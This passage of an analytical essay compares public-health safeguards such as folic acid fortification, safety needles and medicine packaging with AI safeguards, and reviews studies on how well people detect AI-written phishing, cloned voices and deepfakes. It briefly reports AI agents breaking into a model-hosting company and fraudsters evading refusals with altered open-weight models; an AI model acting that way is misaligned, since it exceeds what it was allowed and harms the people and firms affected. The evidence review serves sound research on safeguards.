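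Prosperity also looks too weak to explain the fall in defects. In Westmark's own data, the richest fifth of countries had 32% fewer defects than the poorest fifth. Even if a country climbed from the bottom fifth to the top within a few years, its defects would therefore fall by only 32%, less than the 44% in the meta-analysis.

Another of her comparisons fails. She compares an American rate of 7.3 per 10,000 before fortification with an identical rate afterwards, taken from a national survey of 4,783 people. At that rate, a group that size would be expected to include three or four cases, far too few to measure a rate, so the later figure must be some other kind of estimate.

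Westmark also cites a review in which Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, rated the certainty of a benefit from fortified flour as very low. Such ratings depend heavily on study design, and nobody has randomly assigned countries to different flour. Randomized trials show that the vitamin works in tablets, and blood tests show that fortified flour raises people's folate. Together, these findings make a benefit likely, but its size remains uncertain.

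Westmark raises the possibility that folic acid contributes to autism, Alzheimer's disease and obesity, all of which became more common after fortification. She rejects this kind of before-and-after reasoning elsewhere. The older worry was that extra folic acid could hide vitamin B12 deficiency in elderly people until it damaged their nerves. Liu and colleagues looked for this among people over 65 in Newfoundland and found no sign of it.

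Her objection about consent is harder to answer with data. A mandate gives the vitamin to men, children and older women without asking them, in order to protect a small number of pregnancies. Under the British law, people can avoid it by reading the ingredients list and buying wholemeal or gluten-free products, so the effort falls on those who don't want the vitamin instead of those who do. Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is and how safe the additive is. Here, a small dose of a vitamin with no established harm prevents a lifelong or fatal condition. The argument for a mandate would be much weaker if the additive had common side effects.

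### Needles that cover themselves

Hospitals provide a more direct test of automatic protection, because nurses can do the same job with either an active or a passive safety device. A used needle can infect a health worker with hepatitis B, hepatitis C or HIV. Many needles now have a safety feature that covers the point after use. With an active device, the worker has to slide a shield or press a button, while a passive device covers the point by itself in normal use.

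*Needlestick Injury Rates According to Different Types of Safety-Engineered Devices* (Tosini, Ciotti and colleagues, 2010) compared passive and active needle-safety devices across 61 French hospitals in 2005 and 2006. The hospitals had bought more than 22 million safety devices, and their staff reported 453 injuries from them, or about two per 100,000 devices. Passive devices had the lowest injury rate, followed by semiautomatic devices, then shields that the worker had to tip over the needle, and finally sliding shields. The order stayed the same when the study accounted for the type of procedure.

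The injury rates are estimates, because health workers don't report every injury and the hospitals supplied their purchase numbers after the fact. Hospitals that paid extra for automatic needles may also have been more careful in other ways. Still, injuries rose steadily with the amount of manual work, which is hard to explain by chance.

The gap between passive and active safeguards may be very large. Campus Vygon's *Needlestick and Sharps Injuries* gives French rates of 5.20 injuries per 100,000 devices for sliding shields, 1.18 for push-buttons and 0.06 for automatic devices. Vygon makes and sells medical devices, so these figures need independent support. Relias Media's *Needlesticks, sharps injuries dropping but safety device push must continue* reports that needlesticks fell 88% at one American hospital after it chose a retractable device that cost about a third more. The hospital's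 laboratory safety officer had said that one device was hard to activate even with both hands.

A Polish survey seems to contradict the French result. Garus-Pakowska, Górajski and Sakowski (2022), in *Non-Safety and Safety Device Sharp Injuries*, asked 280 nurses how often they had hurt themselves in the previous year. The averages of 0.12 injuries per nurse with passive needles and 0.11 with active ones were not significantly different. Both were far below the 0.50 for ordinary needles.

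The survey is a weak test of which type is safer. Only 14 nurses reported an injury from a passive needle and 10 from an active one. The researchers didn't know how many needles of each type the nurses used, and someone who uses ten times as many passive needles may well have more accidents with them even if each needle is safer. A third of the nurses also said they didn't know the difference between the two mechanisms, so some may have put their injuries in the wrong category. The French study deserves more weight because it divided the number of injuries by the number of devices.

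Other research shows that safety needles work but provides less evidence about which type to buy. *Use of safety-engineered devices by healthcare workers for intravenous and/or phlebotomy procedures* (Ballout, Diab and colleagues, 2016) pooled 22 studies, only one of them randomized. Injuries per worker fell by 72% with safety devices for intravenous procedures and by 43% with those for drawing blood. The reviewers left out active devices because they considered passive ones better, so their results can't show which type protects workers better. *Reduction of needlestick injuries in healthcare personnel at a university hospital* reports that injuries fell by 21.9% at a German hospital that introduced both types, and suggests that staff may not always have activated the safety feature properly.

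Safety needles might also make workers feel protected and so throw needles away less carefully, according to a suggestion cited in *Causes of Needlestick and Sharps Injuries When Using Devices* (Dulon, Stranzinger and colleagues, 2020). The paper's records of 835 injuries in Germany give this little support, since disposal accounted for similar shares of injuries with safety devices (30.5%) and ordinary ones (28.6%).

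### Medicine caps and the lulling effect

The same suspicion arose earlier about child-resistant caps, which some children can open even when a parent has closed them properly. The US test requires that at least 80% of young children fail to open the package within ten minutes, even after an adult has shown them how.

In a 1996 article in *JAMA*, Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated how child-resistant caps affected deaths from oral prescription medicines, which have required the caps since 1974. He allowed for changes in how much medicine people used and for the long-term decline in accidental deaths of children. The death rate among children under five was up to 45% lower than he would have expected without the caps, or about 24 fewer deaths a year. The estimate depends on how fast deaths would have fallen anyway, which nobody could observe.

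The economist W. Kip Viscusi had reached a much less favorable conclusion in *The Lulling Effect* (1984). He found no significant drop in aspirin poisonings that he could credit to the caps, and an increase in poisonings from other painkillers, which weren't yet required to have them. He estimated about 3,500 additional poisonings a year. He thought parents overrated the caps and became less careful about where they kept medicines, including those in ordinary bottles, which is the same kind of risk compensation that Peltzman claimed to see in drivers. Some parents also found the caps such a nuisance that they left them off.

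Rising acetaminophen sales could explain part of the increase, because the drug was replacing aspirin in those years, and more bottles in the home give children more chances to find one. Viscusi counted poisonings, most of which are not fatal, while Rodgers counted deaths. In 2002 Rodgers applied his method to aspirin and estimated that the caps had reduced child deaths from aspirin by 34%.

Rodgers's estimates already include the effect of any carelessness with the medicines he studied, because they measure deaths after parents had adjusted their behavior. They would miss any deaths that carelessness caused with other products. But child deaths from all poisonings fell by about three-quarters between 1970 and 1985, so any such deaths were too few to reverse the overall improvement. Parents may well have been lulled to some degree, but the evidence doesn't suggest that children would have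 been safer without the caps.

### Frieden's pyramid

Thomas Frieden, who was director of the CDC at the time, turned the general pattern into a ranking. Frieden (2010), in *A Framework for Public Health Action*, arranges health measures in a pyramid with five levels. Those at the bottom should do the most good, because they reach more people and ask less of each one. From the bottom up, the levels are:

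1. **Social and economic conditions**, such as less poverty and better education.
2. **A healthier context**, such as clean water, fluoridation or less salt in packaged food. People have to make an effort *not* to benefit from these.
3. **Long-lasting protection**, such as a vaccination, which requires reaching each person but only once or occasionally.
4. **Continuing medical care**, such as treatment for high blood pressure, which fails if patients stop taking their pills.
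5. **Education and counseling**, which depend on people changing their own behavior.

Smoking shows why Frieden expects little from the top level. Clear personal advice from a doctor doubles the share of smokers who quit, but 90% of those who want to quit still don't. He still supports giving it, since education is sometimes the only measure available, and he recommends working at every level at once. He also points out that the measures near the top are the easiest politically, which helps explain why governments like them.

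Frieden illustrates the ranking with examples but doesn't test it systematically. *An Effectiveness Hierarchy of Preventive Interventions*, by Capewell and Capewell, collects more evidence for it. Brief advice to drinkers costs about $2,700 for each year of healthy life saved, while a 50% increase in alcohol tax costs about $330. Advice to eat less salt has achieved little. Sustained pressure on British food companies to change their recipes did better, and regulation in countries such as Finland did better still.

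Some of Capewell and Capewell's other evidence is weaker. They cite a European scale that awards 30 points for tobacco prices and 2 for telephone quitlines, but such points are based on judgments about what works as well as measurements. Their best example for exercise is Cuba, where the share of physically active adults rose by 37% after an economic collapse made fuel scarce, but no government would choose an economic collapse as a health policy. They acknowledge that the evidence is sparse and that they may have quoted it selectively.

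The folic acid results fit the ranking, as do the French needle study and, less directly, the medicine caps. But the pyramid puts voluntary and compulsory fortification on the same second level, since both change the food and not the eater, even though voluntary fortification reached a tenth of products and compulsory fortification reached nearly the whole supply of enriched grain. The pyramid ranks measures by how much effort they require from the public and leaves out whether companies will supply them.

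### Do demanding measures widen inequality?

Measures that rely on individual effort tend to help people who have the time, money and education to follow them. Capewell and Capewell argue that such measures can therefore widen health gaps, while changes to the environment benefit everyone and sometimes narrow those gaps. Supplement use in England differs greatly by ethnicity and deprivation, which is consistent with their claim about individual effort.

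Direct evidence for the theory is patchy. In 2013 Theo Lorenc and colleagues examined systematic reviews that had compared the effects of measures on richer and poorer groups. They found some signs that media campaigns widened inequalities, and that raising tobacco prices and providing free resources narrowed them. Many types of measure had too little data to judge. Contrary to the theory, workplace smoking bans also appeared to widen inequalities, even though they require no initiative from smokers.

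America's 1998 folic acid mandate protected women without requiring them to do anything, but it worked through foods that some Hispanic women ate less often, so they benefited less. Schoenaker and colleagues warn that Britain's mandate could repeat the problem because it covers only one kind of flour. A woman who mostly eats rice, cornmeal or imported flour will get little folic acid from it and will depend on supplements, which fewer than one in five women in England take in time.

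## Does public-health evidence carry over to AI?

William Haddon saw an injury as energy reaching the body in amounts, or at rates, that it can't withstand (Runyan and Baker, 2009, *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*). A chatbot transfers no such energy. But Runyan and Baker recommend his strategies for almost any public health problem, because their argument for passive measures is that people can't be relied on to do the right thing every time.

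That argument applies easily to AI. Someone who consults a chatbot many times a day can't check every answer, just as households forget to boil their water. With so many users, even rare failures also happen often. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose AI has reached billions of people. If a billion people each had one conversation a day, a failure rate of one in a million would still mean 1,000 failures daily.

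A few AI companies can change the product for everyone, as flour producers could, and they can do it faster than carmakers, who had to wait for drivers to replace their cars. But mistakes spread just as quickly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how a faulty update to a popular security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

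### Attackers who adapt

Fraudsters change their methods when a safeguard stops them, whereas the forces in a crash don't change when cars get safer. Medicine packaging is a closer comparison than car safety because it also has to protect people from a deliberate attacker.

In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide after they reached stores. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded by requiring most over-the-counter medicines to have packaging that would show signs of tampering. FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) describes what followed. Three more people died in 1986, again from hard capsules, which pull apart into two halves. The agency then required a second protective feature on packages of unsealed capsules. In 1991 two people died after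 taking counterfeit Sudafed capsules laced with cyanide, although the original package had met the rules. The counterfeit capsules were too large and had no logo, the foil had been cut, and the lot numbers inside didn't match the carton.

Tamper-evident packaging is a passive safeguard until the customer opens it. The manufacturer adds the seal, but it protects only people who notice that it is broken. The FDA changed its term for these packages from "tamper-resistant" to "tamper-evident" because success "depends significantly on consumer vigilance". Similarly, a label on an AI-generated video protects only viewers who notice it.

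FDA also tried to make tampering harder. Its *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998) required manufacturers to seal every hard capsule so that nobody could open and rejoin it without leaving obvious signs. The agency decided against banning the capsules because many people find them easier to swallow and some medicines don't work well as tablets. It also rejected harder-to-open packages, which might have put off elderly and disabled people. AI vendors face a similar choice when fraudsters exploit a feature that other people value.

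According to the FDA, the 1982 packaging rule reduced the risk significantly, but there were too few deaths to show how much of the improvement came from the packaging. The poisoner also had to tamper with packages one at a time, while a fraudster can send different versions of a message to thousands of people and see which works.

Drug resistance is a better guide to what happens when the attacker keeps adapting. Within six years of penicillin's introduction, most samples of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from British hospitals were resistant to it. Resistance to vaccines is much rarer, and *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (Kennedy and Read, 2017) suggests two reasons. Vaccines usually act before the germ has multiplied, which leaves fewer chances for resistant mutants to appear. They also provoke an immune response against many parts of the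 germ at once, whereas a drug typically attacks very few. Treating HIV with several drugs at once gives patients some of the same advantage.

The equivalent for fraud would be to stop a scam early with several independent safeguards, such as a model's refusal, a phone network's check and a bank's hold on the payment. The comparison probably makes these safeguards look stronger than they are, because germs mutate at random, while a fraudster can find out which safeguard stopped the scam, change that part and tell others how. Fraudsters can also avoid the model's refusal by using an altered open-weight model. Something similar happened with the pneumococcal vaccine, when strains that it didn't target became more common.

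Kennedy and Read note that vaccines and drugs kept substantially improving public health after the first resistant germs appeared. An AI safeguard can likewise remain useful after someone finds a way around it, although how well it worked at launch will then be a poor guide to how well it works a year later.

### Users who want what the safeguard blocks

Most people in a car want to survive a crash, but a person asking a chatbot for help with self-harm may want what the safeguard withholds. The closest public-health parallel is a 1998 British rule that limited packs of paracetamol (acetaminophen) sold in ordinary shops to 8 grams, a dose that should rarely be toxic.

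*Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* reports that studies of pack-size limits generally found small benefits, some of them not statistically significant. Two Scottish studies found no change. The limits were easy to get around. Three years after they were introduced, 46% of people who came to hospital in London with an overdose had bought potentially toxic amounts in ways that went against the spirit of the rule. Limits on a chatbot are even easier to get around, because users can switch to another chatbot without going anywhere.

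The American experience with loperamide, a diarrhea medicine that some people misuse in large doses, is more encouraging. Reports of intentional misuse and suspected suicide had been rising but fell after the FDA issued warnings and restricted packaging, according to *Loperamide cases reported to United States poison centers, 2010–2022*. The study can't show that the FDA's actions caused the fall. Together, the two cases suggest that an obstacle can help even when users themselves are trying to get past it, but that the benefit may be modest.

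### Products that change and answers that vary

Researchers could pool years of crash data to estimate how well seat belts work because a belt stays much the same after it leaves the factory. The seasonal flu vaccine is a partial match for AI because the virus keeps changing and making the vaccine less effective, but a dose doesn't change after it is injected. A hosted model, which runs on the vendor's computers, can change overnight without the user noticing. A test of an AI safeguard therefore applies only to the version tested, and someone has to repeat it after each important change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns that the signals companies use to monitor their systems can become outdated as models and users adapt to each other.

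The same answer can also help one person and harm another. A list of dangerous drug combinations may protect a careful patient and assist someone planning an overdose. Early airbags had a similar problem until manufacturers added sensors to distinguish children from adults. An AI filter that checks only the text can't distinguish the patient from the person planning an overdose if their answers are identical. It must block both answers or allow both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

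Filters also have a mathematical limit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite string of text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. For some policies, no such algorithm exists, so perfect filtering can't be guaranteed in general. The proof doesn't establish how often real filters make mistakes or whether a particular filter is good enough. According to the paper, a filter can also create risk through what it blocks, even if it catches everything unsafe.

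Public health has no good match for a product whose behavior varies from one conversation to the next. Medicines affect patients differently, but the tablets in a bottle are meant to be identical. A chatbot may refuse a request in one conversation and grant it in another because the user phrased it differently or had been talking for hours. Its efficacy has to be an average over many conversations, and that average depends on which conversations the testers choose.

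### What nobody has counted

The United States keeps a census of fatal road crashes, but the closest equivalent for AI is the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of submitted news stories. Its incident numbers had reached 1,697 by September 2026. The catalog is broad enough to include a case in which a police officer used a license-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing.

Mengesha and colleagues explain why such counts don't measure danger. The number of reports depends on three things at once:

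**reported incidents ≈ amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported**

If AI use doubles and journalists report twice the share of harms, the number of reports quadruples even though each use is no more dangerous.

Researchers can calculate collisions per mile for self-driving cars tested on California's public roads, because the state requires companies to report collisions and also records the miles the cars drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lacked a comparable measure of use for deepfakes, so it estimated how widely people used deepfake tools from the number of users who had starred eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The paper concluded that statistical models alone couldn't determine the risk from such data, and proposed that expert panels judge whether a harm is, for instance, rare, spreading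 or under control.

Self-harm involving chatbots is even harder to measure. Mengesha and colleagues searched the incident database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They counted two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The jump mostly reflects a change in what people reported. Both 2024 cases were individual suicides, while the 2025 entries included safety tests and composite reports, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about its users.

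Fraud complaint data have a different gap, since victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report for 2025, and KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. The bureau said the true figures could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Confirmed AI-assisted fraud made up $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, or about 7%.

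News-based databases also miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and subtle persuasion are probably undercounted because they rarely produce a single event to report. Every account came from a journalist, regulator or other third party rather than from a child.

Vendors hold much better data, including conversation logs, but what they publish is hard to interpret. A company that bans more accounts this year may have more criminals among its users or may have looked harder for them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies this bias in disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

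New reporting rules will fill little of the gap for everyday users. California's law covers only a handful of leading developers, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Even when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In October 2026 a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. But *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a process designed around breaches, hacks and similar events, which would probably miss a teenager's growing dependence on a companion app.

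As a result, nobody can yet fill in the population-effect formula for an AI safeguard as researchers did for seat belts:

| Quantity | Seat belts | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | Census of deaths | Unknown; reports give a minimum |
| Uptake | Roadside surveys | Vendors can count the accounts covered, but not the people at risk who use other tools |
| Efficacy | Comparison of two people in the same car | Tests can show how many harmful requests a safeguard blocks, but not how much harm that prevents |
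| Risk among people covered, compared with everyone | Rough estimates from surveys and crash records | Unknown |

Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to close. A vendor could turn on break reminders for a random half of its adult users and compare the two groups. This would be a cleaner test than most of those available for cars, but outsiders can't run it without the vendor's cooperation.

### Can safety engineering fill the gap?

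Without injury data, some researchers have turned to the general principles of safety engineering. University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024), a white paper, questions whether "guardrails" is too simple an idea and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. One established tool is the hierarchy of controls, which workplace safety specialists use to rank protections from most to least reliable. Applied to a chatbot, it might look like this:

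1. **Elimination:** the vendor leaves out a dangerous feature, such as undressing people in photographs.
2. **Substitution:** minors get a version without romantic role-play.
3. **Engineering controls:** a filter stands between the model and the user.
4. **Administrative controls:** the vendor provides warnings, rules and training.
5. **Personal protective equipment:** the user checks the answer, the nearest equivalent to wearing a hard hat.

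A model's refusals belong at the third level, because training usually teaches the model to withhold dangerous knowledge without removing it. Most of the controls developers describe are also at that level. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) summarizes Google DeepMind's controls on released models as safety training and filters, and OpenAI's as training and guardrails.

The hierarchy helps identify options that a company has skipped, especially at the first two levels, but it doesn't show how well any of them works. A metal guard on a saw blocks a hand every time, while an AI filter can miss a reworded request, so the third level may not belong above the fourth and fifth, where it is usually ranked.

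Kroll and colleagues' *Unsafe at Any AUC* takes its title from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book, which rejected the car industry's habit of blaming drivers for crashes. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's accuracy. The paper argues that safety depends on the whole system, including the company's incentives and the people who use the product, and that good parts can still combine into a dangerous system. A chatbot that passes its tests may therefore still be unsafe in the app that uses it.

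They also object to designs that leave the hardest decisions to users and then blame them for the outcome. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman whom its software had failed to recognize, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. But people who only supervise a machine tend to become complacent, which makes them poor backups. This is a serious objection to relying on users to catch a chatbot's mistakes.

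The examples show that such failures happen and that tests of individual parts can miss them. Because Kroll and colleagues chose well-known disasters, the examples can't show how often everyday AI products fail in this way, or whether a filter prevents more harm than a warning. Their argument is also a reason not to rely on filters alone.

Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) proposes regulating companion chatbots more like drugs and medical devices. US regulators require evidence that a drug is safe before it goes on sale and can withdraw it later. The commentary argues that a similar approach would justify removing addictive features and banning companion chatbots for minors.

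The commentary makes a reasonable case that companies shouldn't be free to sell a risky product to children just because nobody has proved harm yet. Its case is much weaker on how large the harm is. It concedes that studies of companion chatbots are "just emerging" and relies partly on research into social media and screen time, which scientists still dispute. It also states as fact that a chatbot convinced a boy to kill himself, although this was an allegation in his parents' lawsuit.

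Drug regulators weigh benefits as well as risks, but the commentary says little about benefits. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that chatbots can extend mental health support to people who otherwise get little. The approval process would also need to change, since Brookings puts the time to market at about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device, and ChatGPT is only four years old.

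## Can people spot AI-assisted scams and fakes?

The evidence on users' own vigilance is strongest for scams, because researchers can show people fakes and count their mistakes. People can miss a fake, or raise a false alarm by mistaking something real for a fake. A false alarm also does harm if it leads someone to ignore a bank's genuine warning. Someone who distrusted everything would catch every fake but also reject everything real, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

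In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes. Average accuracy was about 56%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. People did somewhat better in newer experiments, but their accuracy varied a lot with the kind of fake.

### Emails, voices, faces and videos

People are fairly good at spotting ordinary phishing emails, which try to trick them into clicking a link or giving up a password. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people each sorted 146 workplace emails. They caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones.

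AI can make scams harder to spot by tailoring each message to its target. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked 70 people to rate how suspicious emails looked. Real tailored phishing scored 1.61 points higher than harmless email, while AI-written tailored phishing scored 0.36 points lower than harmless email. These ratings don't show how many people would have clicked. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked a link in AI-written emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for the control emails. The AI did the work for about a fiftieth of what the experts cost, according to *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails*.

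Cloned voices are harder to catch. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 voices with a commercial tool and played short clips to 300 listeners. The listeners caught 60.8% of the clones and mistook 32.6% of the real voices for AI. Another 304 listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they said yes about 80% of the time. This second test is closer to a scam call asking for bail money, where a grandparent is wondering whether the caller is really their grandson, not whether the voice is AI-generated.

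In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that people did worse with clones from the same tool. Their 172 participants, aged 18 to 30, caught 51% of the clones and mistook 44% of the real voices for clones. They heard each clip once, for about three seconds. Barrington and colleagues found that longer clips were easier to judge, so a voice on a real phone call may be slightly easier to judge too.

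In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested 22 listeners with 16 clips based on actual scam scripts. The listeners correctly judged whether a voice was AI or human only 37.5% of the time. The experiment is too small to show that people do worse than chance, and the human clips came from just two speakers reading scripted "ums", which may have made them sound artificial. The experiment does suggest why people struggle, since listeners relied on pauses and filler words that the AI voices also had.

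How well people detect fake faces depends heavily on the pictures, and newer fakes aren't always harder to spot. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on faces from five image generators. Before any training, people judging one picture at a time were correct about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020, but 78% with GPT-5 and 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose faces often looked too perfect.

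Guo and colleagues' participants averaged 65% on faces made with a generator called StyleGAN3. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), ordinary viewers caught only 31% of StyleGAN3 faces and did worse overall than if they had guessed. The choice of pictures may explain part of the gap, because Gray and colleagues left out faces with glasses, and Guo and colleagues found that mismatched glasses were a common giveaway. A scammer can also discard flawed pictures. Knowing what the person looks like may not help either, according to *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, which tested pictures of celebrities made with ChatGPT.

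In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people watched two sets of 40 video clips. They missed about half of the fakes and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the real clips. Both sets were several years old, and today's fakes may well be better. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) did better, catching 72% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 21% of the real videos.

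| Material | Experiment | People | Fakes caught | Real items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | *NEST-Phish* | 30 | 75% | 11% |
| Cloned voices | Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 33% |
| Cloned voices | Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 51% | 44% |
| Faces | Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 57% | 26% |
| Videos | Hashmi and colleagues | 110 | 47–51% | 24–28% |
| Videos | *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 | 72% | 21% |

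*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) reports the best result for human viewers, who beat every automatic detector on five-second videos. But the researchers averaged many viewers' ratings of each video, which cancels out individual mistakes, whereas someone on a video call with a supposed boss has only their own judgment.

Spotting fakes is probably harder in real life than in these tests, because most participants knew that some items were fake. People also don't know when they are wrong. Hashmi and colleagues' participants rated their confidence about 12 percentage points above their accuracy, and in Ivory and colleagues' experiment, confidence did not predict who was right about a voice. A warning to "check if you're unsure" therefore does little for people who are confident but wrong.

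### The San Diego phishing trial

Training is the obvious remedy if people are poor at spotting fakes. The best test of it ran at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, between January and October 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyzed the results for 19,789 employees.

The hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups and sent every employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Anyone who clicked the link failed that month's test. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, they saw a training page with either advice or an interactive exercise, and the training was either general or tailored to the email they had just fallen for.

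Averaged over the ten emails used in the trial, 13.76% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.04% of the trained groups. This is a difference of 1.7 percentage points, though reports of the trial often give it as 1.7%. In a statistical model that allowed for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%, a small effect that is unlikely to be due to chance.

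The choice of email mattered far more. A message about a suspended Outlook account fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change in vacation policy fooled 30.8%. The trial used ready-made templates, not AI-written messages, but if AI makes the average scam more convincing, it could easily erase a gain of 1.7 points.

The hospital also required a security course every year. Employees who had just completed it failed as often as those who had taken it more than a year before.

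### Why the training did so little

In any given month, most people didn't see the training, because only those who clicked were sent to it. But people who didn't click one month were still at risk in later months. In the first month 9.7% of staff failed, and by the eighth month 56% had failed at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and then fell for the last one.

Those who reached the training mostly ignored it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. They were at work and had other things to do. Fatigue doesn't seem to be the reason, since completion was no lower among people who had seen the training before. Earlier laboratory studies found larger benefits, but they used volunteers, who in one study spent 15 minutes on the material.

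The content may matter as well. People who had finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later than people who had left one unfinished. This could be because conscientious people finish exercises, although finishing a plain page of advice brought no such benefit. Each additional page of plain advice that someone completed went with 18.5% higher odds of failing, perhaps only because people who keep clicking see the page repeatedly. Even if the interactive exercises caused the whole 19% difference, people finished only about a fifth of them, so the overall reduction would be about 4%.

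The trial covered one organization and counted clicks, not stolen passwords, but its result fits with other large experiments. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months and found that this kind of training made people slightly more likely to fall for phishing. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain et al., 2024) found a small benefit from the training, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing another test worked just as well. The benefit may come from the reminder that phishing exists rather than from the lesson.

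### Does short training ever work?

Training seems to work better when people complete it. Guo and colleagues gave half their participants a five-minute video and ten practice questions on AI-generated faces in general. The others got a shorter lesson on the one generator used in the test. The table shows how often each group judged a single picture correctly before and after the lesson.

| Generator | General lesson | Lesson on that generator |
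|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5 | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

These gains are much larger than the hospital's. The specific lesson worked best, but people who receive a suspicious profile picture don't know which generator made it. The general lesson, the one a school or charity could realistically teach, had no significant effect for GPT-5. For three of the five generators, it also made people more likely to call real photographs fake.

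Gray and colleagues found that after five minutes of training, ordinary viewers caught 51% of fake faces, compared with 31% in a separate untrained group. But they also called about half of the real faces fake, so their overall accuracy was still no better than chance. Only super-recognizers, people with an exceptional memory for faces, did better than chance after training.

It is unclear how long the gain lasts. Guo and colleagues retested 342 of their participants after five months and found no significant decline. This is the most encouraging result on training, but the main test reused the same pictures, and the people who returned may have been more motivated. Participants did about as well on a set of new pictures, although these weren't matched to the old ones in difficulty. Results from phishing research are less encouraging. Studies cited by Ho and colleagues found that scores on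 security quizzes fell back to their old level within four or five months, and in one case within a month.

Lessons on spotting fakes can go out of date, even for people who remember them perfectly. Learning to look for mismatched earrings won't help once newer generators draw matching ones. Feedback may also help only a little. In their experiment, Hashmi and colleagues told participants the right answer after each video and then showed them the same videos again, but accuracy rose only to 68%.

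### One mistake in a hundred messages

A small chance of being fooled adds up over many messages. Suppose someone has a 2% chance of falling for each scam message they receive, and that the messages are independent of each other. The chance of getting through 100 of them unharmed is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 87%:

**chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

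where p is the chance of failing on one message and n is the number of messages. If training cuts p to 1.5%, which would be a better result than the hospital's in relative terms, the chance of at least one failure is still 78%.

Assuming that clicks are independent makes this look somewhat worse than it is. The average failure rate across all the hospital's emails was about 12.7%. If every click had been independent, roughly 65% of the staff would have failed at least once, but only 56% did. Some people are more gullible than average and account for more than their share of the failures.

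The value of training also depends on how much harm each failure does. In the example, training cuts the expected number of failures by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5. If each failure costs a person $50, that saves them $25 on average. The 78% figure matters more when a single mistake can be ruinous, as when someone sends their life savings to a fraudster. Organizations are at even greater risk, because an attacker may need only one stolen password to get in. Even the hospital's least successful email would have drawn about 360 clicks if it had gone to every employee.

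### Measures that need little action

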